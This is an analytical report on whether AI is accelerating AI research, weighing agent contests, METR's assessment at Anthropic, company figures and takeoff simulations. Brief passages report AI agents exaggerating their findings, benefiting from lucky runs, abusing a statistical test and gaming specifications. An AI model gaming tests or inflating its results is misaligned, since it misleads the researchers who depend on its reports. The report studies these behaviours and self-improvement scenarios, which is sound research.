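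The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, a lack of original contributions, and prose that was very hard to understand. However, the agents reported their findings honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found that they had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's test had exaggerated their claims.

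The agents' own reviewing assistants never recommended accepting a draft. If AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers might be able to use its judgement as a reward in training. But both papers deserved rejection, so an assistant that rejected everything would have done just as well. The assistants were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright.

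Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in another way. Some of the study's leaders have also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, and they acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The researchers repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

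Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch AI's test.

Agents that choose their own questions also seem better at doing experiments correctly than at finding something new. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two AI models review five papers by such agents. On a scale of 1 to 5, the two models' average ratings were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. However, AI reviewers may not judge novelty reliably.

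### Improvements that AI has found

AI has improved AI systems when a program could score each attempt. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, starts from existing code and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system tests them, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which sped up that operation by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's improved method of scheduling tasks in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

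The two figures for Gemini show that this kind of improvement can reduce training time only slightly. A 23% increase in speed shortens an operation by about 19%. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the operation took about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals about two days of growth.

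AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster Gemini training is a small example of recursive self-improvement. But the feedback is very weak. If research output rises in proportion to compute, using the saved 1% to search for the next improvement would raise the next saving from 1% to about 1.01%. The original saving lasts as long as Google uses the same operation, but it is essentially a one-off gain.

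In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind reported a much larger gain at the payments firm Klarna, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Engineers had probably optimised that model less thoroughly than Gemini, so the result is weak evidence that leading models could gain as much. Doubling training speed lets a company run twice as many experiments of the same kind, but the next AlphaEvolve search may not find another doubling.

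The strongest example from 2026 involves a training method rather than faster code. In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using judgements from a weaker one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct answers, a score of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6%, and 0.97 to 79.4%.

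Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute and model use. This was a large improvement on a real research problem, but the comparison favours the agents because the two people were adjusting existing methods and had far fewer working hours.

If a method like this let a model train a stronger successor using its own imperfect judgements, the successor might be able to do the same for the next model, and the gains could compound. But one score on one set of chat preferences is not enough to show this. The agents had closed nearly the whole gap the test could measure, and going further would require the method to work for new tasks and much stronger models.

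*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the company Prime Intellect, reports a broader comparison. It covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a contest to train a small language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The agents knew that a better recipe existed but had no internet access.

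| Model | Share of the human gain after 24 hours | Share by the end of its best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Almost every model found similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models rejected ideas after one unlucky run or a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, retried old ideas after the training recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made the recipe worse separately but better together.

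To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with random settings it could not choose, and the average had to pass. This prevented agents from benefiting from lucky runs as they had in Epoch AI's test. Prime Intellect had introduced rules like this after earlier agents abused the statistical test, so a developer can guard against some inflated results by designing the test well.

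Fable 5's best recipe needed 17% fewer steps than the starting one. If each step took no longer than before, the same chips could run about a fifth more experiments with networks of this kind. This saving can feed back into research, but compute growing fivefold a year would provide the same gain in only about six weeks. Prime Intellect is also unsure whether the improvements would work in larger models.

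None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method. People had made deeper contributions to a related contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of calculating weight updates that came out of original research in 2024 and cut training time by 21%. That is a slightly larger percentage than Fable 5 cut from the number of training steps with all its changes over nearly nine days. The agents' starting recipe already used Muon.

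Fable 5 may be starting to make deeper changes too. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, but Fable 5 added new ideas to the best existing solution.

Fable 5 achieved 82% of the human gain in Prime Intellect's contest but found no improvement in Epoch AI's test, even though it had more GPU-hours there (3,000, compared with about 1,700 from eight chips running for 8.7 days in the contest). The difference probably comes from the kind of progress each task allowed. In the contest, an agent could run many quick experiments and accumulate small gains from ideas like those in published work. In Epoch AI's test, matching SDPO required a single, less familiar idea that might show no benefit until the agent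 had implemented it correctly.

METR warned in July 2026 that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Prime Intellect's study is valuable partly because it includes the models that achieved very little.

### Lacking skill and lacking room

None of the failures is good evidence that training methods are close to their limits. A failed search is strong evidence that something doesn't exist only if the searcher would probably have found it if it existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a much better training method exists. If an AI would find such a method 5% of the time, its failure should lower that estimate only to 49%. If it would find one 90% of the time, its failure should lower the estimate to 9%.

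Epoch AI's test suggests that the models of mid-2026 were much closer to the first case. A better method existed, but neither model found anything nearly as good. Similar agents could fail to improve a leading company's training recipe even if a much better one were possible.

Successes are better evidence than failures of how much room for improvement exists, because they prove there was at least some. But the gains so far are small. The best human entry in Prime Intellect's contest was about 1.27 times as efficient as the starting recipe, measured in steps, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gains of this size are consistent with the argument for modest self-improvement, which fails only if software can improve by more than a factor of two or three. The case for improvement beyond that still rests on the history of software progress and the example of the brain.

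AI's lack of research skill can keep self-improvement modest for now, however much room software has to improve. The same weakness is visible at OpenAI. According to a November 2026 article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company's researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important suggestions.

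But skill can improve with the next model, whereas a true limit on fixed hardware would remain. In the first 24 hours of Prime Intellect's contest, Claude Opus 5 achieved more than twice as much of the human gain as Claude Opus 4.8. These are the best of a few noisy runs, so the exact ratio means little, but results from one model can clearly become outdated quickly. The tests become outdated too. New models may already have read about SDPO, so Epoch AI can no longer use it to test whether they can invent a training method, and will need a fresh human discovery each time it repeats the experiment.

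## How much AI is speeding up AI development

An AI that can't invent a good training method can still speed up the people who do, by writing their code, running their experiments and monitoring their training runs. Tests of AI working alone do not measure this help. It should make a company's models improve faster, but outsiders rarely get the data to check.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

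The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

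The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from different benchmarks. METR estimates that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of this result comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

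The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure is lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

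METR based its overall judgement on other evidence too, much of it unpublished. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

### How much faster the software must be improving

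METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. If that is right, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled, because growth in compute supplied part of the earlier progress and its contribution did not speed up.

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. Suppose also that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15). If training compute still grows fivefold, software efficiency has to grow 45-fold a year, a gain that would have taken about three and a half years at the old rate.

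METR finds its own result surprising for a similar reason. It reasons that because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's summary in German.

If the index is a fair measure of capability, this is evidence against the claim that software has little room left to improve. That claim is true only if the best possible software is no more than two or three times as efficient as the best known. In this example, software efficiency would have grown almost sevenfold in a year even at the bottom of METR's range, which is 1.3 times the old pace. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout, and some of the gains may have depended on that.

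### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI's help. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. It cannot yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though they described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. So the acceleration, if it is real, began before AI could run research on its own.

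Karthik Tadepalli, who built the model of capability and efficiency described earlier, thinks 80% is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them twice as much compute for experiments, because otherwise they wouldn't have enough chips to test their extra ideas. Software progress then doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44% to AI and 36% to additional experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to everything else.

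Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, but chips were scarce in 2026, so the actual increase may have been smaller. If AI had doubled researchers' productivity but Anthropic could raise experiment compute by only 50%, AI's contribution would be 54% by the same calculation. One could also credit AI with all 80%, because the additional chips would have been much less useful without it.

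The choice between these ways of counting matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. If AI made research labour 3.5 times as effective and Anthropic increased experiment compute by the same factor, software progress would be 3.5 times as fast, the increase needed in the example above. With experiment compute unchanged, it would be only about twice as fast (3.5^0.55). Some of the speed-up at Anthropic may therefore depend on growth in experiment compute, which a purely software-driven loop would not have.

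### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. METR concluded, with little confidence, that no bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. Without that evidence, this conclusion is one of the hardest for anyone else to assess.

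Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

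Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data and dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The public has some reason to want independent figures. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a twofold one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centered just below 2, and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was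 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Other limits would remain even if Anthropic published everything. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR cautioned in its report that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming so easy that the best models get similar scores. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

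Growth could also be faster than estimated. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's figures for its staff are much higher than METR's estimate. Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions by September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. In the second quarter, engineers merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level.

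The baselines differ a little, but research surely did not become five times as productive from one quarter to the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

The figure might still set a lower bound. In a note from July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model where output grows with the square root of the amount of code and everything else stays the same, 8 times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. But if half of the new code is padding, the useful increase is fourfold and output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

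In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, it had already raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

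Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if it were literally true. Anthropic would be just as well off if it gave up AI and its technical employees each did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. This is very unlikely, according to the essay. A twelvefold gain would be even less plausible, though under Greenblatt's formula it conflicts less with METR's estimate, because 12 times the labour with no more experiment compute speeds up software progress only about fourfold.

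Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index based on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached full autonomy.

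Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this index, and the company acknowledges the risk in having AI assess AI's work. The index also measures a share of work rather than the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The dates are more informative, because Claude led almost none of the work in February, four months after the acceleration began. AI-led research therefore cannot explain the early part of the acceleration.

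In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Doubling an agent's success rate can be enough to make delegating to it save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the researcher has to redo every failure. At a success rate of 23%, delegating takes 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the task oneself. At 46% it takes 2.6 hours, a small saving, and at 79% it takes 1.6. Agents can therefore improve at a steady rate for years with little effect on the pace of research, and then begin to help a lot.

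Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

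Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to contradict this in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. METR (2026) noted in July that some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's abilities help improve models, while others reserve it for feedback above some strength. AI's help may also have kept DeepMind's progress steady while new ideas became harder to find, in which case AI could be a major factor even if progress has not accelerated.

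Google DeepMind's report is mainly useful for comparison. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one reports a clear acceleration, so a high share of AI-written code is evidently not enough to clearly speed up development.

### Did reasoning models start the faster trend?

Progress in AI capabilities had already sped up once before October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics tests, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months.

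Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the eight candidate trends were curves that accelerate continuously, as progress might under a strengthening feedback loop, and several of these curves predicted individual measures well. The evidence therefore favours a single change of pace but does not rule out compounding.

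WeirdML showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards had caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI can't isolate that cause because companies also began using more inference compute at about the same time.

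The start of large-scale reinforcement learning could explain part of METR's result. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year in the eleven months before that release and 20 points a year afterwards, their average rate over the baseline would be about 14 points a year. A later rate of 20 would then look like a 1.4-fold acceleration, even though the rate had not changed since February 2025. If the rate had tripled rather than doubled with reasoning models, the apparent acceleration would be about 1.6-fold.

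That reaches the lower part of METR's interval but not its central estimate. It also assumes that Anthropic's pace changed as soon as it released a reasoning model. Only figures for each stage of training could show how much reinforcement learning contributed, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR's public report gives none.

If reinforcement learning were the whole explanation, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast for 2026 or 2027 should be starting to appear. Progress at Anthropic had instead sped up further by October 2026, though it could still slow within the forecast period.

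Another possible cause is a change in which company leads. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic made up more of the total. A graph of the best model from any company can likewise bend upward when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead.

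### Why a doubled pace settles neither side

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of software progress. Let L be the strength of the loop, on the scale where it sustains itself at 1. If people, chips and other outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, the growth model behind that threshold eventually settles at

growth with feedback = growth without feedback / (1 − L)

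With L at 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, then a quarter, then an eighth, and together they add up to twice the original. Software then improves twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. For software to improve 3.5 times as fast, L must be about 0.71, which is still below the threshold. At Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, feedback would make software improve only 11 to 25% faster. If METR is right about AI's share, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thinks.

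A loop that had just passed the threshold could produce the same doubling in its first year. The table shows the points gained since the acceleration began by a company whose models previously gained 10 points a year. In the compounding case, the pace starts at about 14 points a year and doubles every year.

| Months | Temporary rise, ending after a year | Lasting rise to twice the pace | Compounding |
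|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 18 | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| 24 | 30 | 40 | 60 |

METR's assessment covers about the first twelve months. In that time the three paths never differ by more than about two points, which is too little to tell them apart with a handful of models and noisy benchmarks. Over the second year, the pace would be the same as the old one, twice as fast or four times as fast, depending on the path. Data as good as METR's should be enough to distinguish the paths by late 2027, if the benchmarks are still hard enough.

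The index alone would not show why progress sped up, so a company would also need to record how much compute its experiments used. If progress accelerated only when experiment compute grew, the feedback would depend on buying or reallocating chips. Continued acceleration while experiment compute stayed flat would be strong evidence of a feedback loop in software alone.

Companies could measure the loop more directly by giving randomly chosen research teams an older model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, if r is 1, the loop sustains itself when every 4.5-point gain on Epoch AI's index doubles research effort. A company could compare teams using models 9 points apart. To meet that threshold, the newer model would have to quadruple total research effort. The company would have to measure finished research, since code volume and staff estimates have proved unreliable, and run the trial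 long enough for experiments to finish. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the same gain in capability was having a larger effect over time.

Tests on tasks that a program can't grade, such as choosing research questions and interpreting ambiguous results, would help show how much of AI research the feedback loop covered. If the pace of progress doubled only on tasks that a program can grade, AI might keep getting faster at optimising code while people still chose the research questions. A similar acceleration on the other tasks would suggest that AI was taking over the parts of research that still depend on people.

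## What modest self-improvement would mean for takeoff speed

Once AI systems do the research, the length of takeoff depends on how much more capability they can get from the same chips and how quickly they get it. The argument for modest self-improvement concludes that takeoff will be slow, but it addresses only the amount of improvement, and a small gain can still arrive quickly.

### The size of the gain and the time it takes

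Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* estimates that cheaper hardware has increased effective compute by a factor of 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold growth a year, so a tenfold improvement in software is worth about one year of recent progress. If software is ten times below its effective limits when AI takes over the research, AI can add one year's worth of progress on the same chips, or four years' worth if software is 10,000 times below them.

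Suppose growth in hardware and data keeps adding half a year's worth of progress every year. The table shows total progress, measured in years at the recent pace, if AI makes the whole software gain either evenly over four years or within four months.

| Software gain | Time AI takes | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 years | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 10 times | 4 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
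| 10,000 times | 4 years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10,000 times | 4 months | 4.2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Recent pace continues | – | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |

After one year, a tenfold gain that took four months looks the same as a 10,000-fold gain that is a quarter complete on a logarithmic scale. They differ later, once the tenfold gain has run out and progress comes only from hardware and data, at half the recent pace. If only a tenfold gain is available, AI will be behind the recent trend after four years, even if it began with rapid progress.

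The small, quick gain is also easier to achieve than the large, quick one. A tenfold gain in four months requires software efficiency to double about every 36 days. A 10,000-fold gain in the same time requires a doubling every nine days, which leaves almost no time to train new models.

Modest gains can also add up. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* predicts that each new generation of agents will make quick gains by finding the improvements within its reach, then run into diminishing returns until stronger agents arrive. If each generation doubled software efficiency and a new one arrived every four months, efficiency would rise eightfold in a year, even though no single generation did more than double it. The argument for modest self-improvement therefore holds only if the combined gain across generations is small.

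### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulated how much progress AI could make on a fixed stock of chips. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It draws four inputs at random from the ranges below, calculates the resulting path of software progress, and repeats this many times.

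| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research labour (r), with chips fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the immediate speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. The average guess implied that software progress would be about 10 times faster. Other methods gave higher figures, but Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

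In the simulation, software doubles when it improves by an amount as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. By this measure, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. They assume software has supplied half of recent progress, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. At 11 days each, these take about nine months.

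With the median inputs, most of the speed comes from the initial jump in research labour, and acceleration plays only a small part. At first, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. But the returns fall by the same amount with every doubling and reach zero at the effective limits, so they drop below 1 when software is a sixth of the way there. Progress slows from that point on.

In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of progress happened within one year, and in 41% it happened within four months. At least ten years' worth happened within one year in 18% of the simulations, and within four months in 12%. For comparison, three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated the first ChatGPT from o3.

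Davidson and Houlden also tried making their model more realistic in two ways. When the AI spent some of its efficiency gains on shortening training runs, the results hardly changed. When AI's help grew gradually over five years, the chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one rose to 32%, though they think this was because they had also used more optimistic inputs.

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its results to at most one significant figure, or about 60% and 20%. They worry most about their assumption about the distance to the effective limits. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will improve capability as much as it has in the past, and that returns will decline steadily. If most of the remaining improvements require enormous experiments, returns could collapse long before software reaches its limits. But a real company would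 probably keep getting new chips, which the simulation leaves out.

The simulation cannot test the claim that self-improvement will be modest, because even its lowest input allows a millionfold gain. In the runs with little progress in the first year, the limit was always slow research, not how much improvement was possible. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that software has less than three years' worth of progress left would multiply the 57% by 0.75, which gives 43%. That person could still consider a fast takeoff a serious possibility.

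### Lambert's case for steady progress

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff. He describes a loop that weakens with each cycle. He expects AI to become central to building its successors, but sees three sources of friction.

One is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and users don't always find the model with the lower error more useful. Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in the training after pretraining is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. While Lambert was a doctoral student, many people had high hopes for an earlier form of automation called AutoML, which searches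 for better network designs and settings, but it never changed Lambert's own work.

Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for them. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

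Here n is the number of workers and s is the share of the work they cannot divide among themselves. If s is 10%, ten workers do the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand do it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can do it more than 10 times as fast.

Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for unsupervised experiments, though this friction worries Lambert least.

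Amdahl's law is a good reason to doubt that a million AI researchers would make progress a million times as fast. But it is compatible with Davidson and Houlden's simulation, whose median speed-up is only a factor of 8. The law would imply a slow takeoff only if the share of research that can't be divided among researchers were much larger. If it were half, for example, research could never go more than twice as fast. Lambert thinks this share consists mainly of the best researchers' intuition and the time experiments take, so the disagreement is largely about whether AI will acquire that intuition.

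Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. How slow that would be depends on the measure used, since linear growth on a capability index can correspond to exponential growth in effective compute. Lambert accepts that AI may still become able to replace most remote workers. His main doubt is whether it will find the new kinds of methods needed to go much further.

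### Twenty years of slow learning

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for a slow takeoff without assuming that software is close to its limits. It distinguishes how fast AI thinks from how fast it learns. A language model may reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but it acquires a deep new skill only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Automating the work of training saves little time, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the chips to finish.

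The essay expects AI to be able to build its own successors just as growth in computing power slows. Further progress then waits for robots:

- From 2028 to 2032, AI becomes able to run the whole process of building the next model.
- By 2030 to 2034, it has made robots useful for most kinds of work, and industry begins converting to robot production.
- By 2034 to 2039, robots and AI can produce as much computing hardware as human industry can.
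- By 2044 to 2050, after about ten yearly doublings, they can produce a thousand times as much.

The essay argues that at that point, building a new model takes a thousandth of the time and centuries of research fit into months, so AI soon finds whatever new methods superintelligence requires.

The essay's author treats this scenario as an upper bound on how long takeoff could last, and gives a 50% chance that takeoff will happen by 2032. The scenario assumes that nobody, human or AI, finds a fundamentally better method for about two decades. One commenter thought that going so long without one would be extraordinary by the standards of the last century. The author replied that the transformer took more than sixty years to invent, but another commenter pointed out that nobody could have used one until computers were fast enough.

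The final step is doubtful. The many steps of a training run have to happen in order, so a thousand times as many chips would not make it a thousand times shorter, though they could run far more experiments at once. Another reader expected investors to start mass-producing robots before AI made them profitable, as they had done with data centres, which would bring the dates forward by a few years.

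This is the best version of the argument for a slow takeoff, because it rests on a specific delay that faster thinking cannot remove. The argument would fail if one discovery let models learn new skills while they worked, because that would remove the delay.

### The forecasts behind AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within about a year. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They have since built a more careful model, described in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

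In this model, AI first takes over a company's coding. It then matches the best human researchers in research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. After that, AI can do the research without people, and it improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Better coding helps less and less because experiments also need chips, so the fastest takeoffs usually depend on improving taste.

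The group checked whether better taste could sustain an acceleration without more chips or better coding. With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, it could not, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took 20% longer than the last. The doublings became shorter in 38% of the simulations. Eth and Davidson's example showed that even a slowing loop can produce a lot of progress if it starts fast enough.

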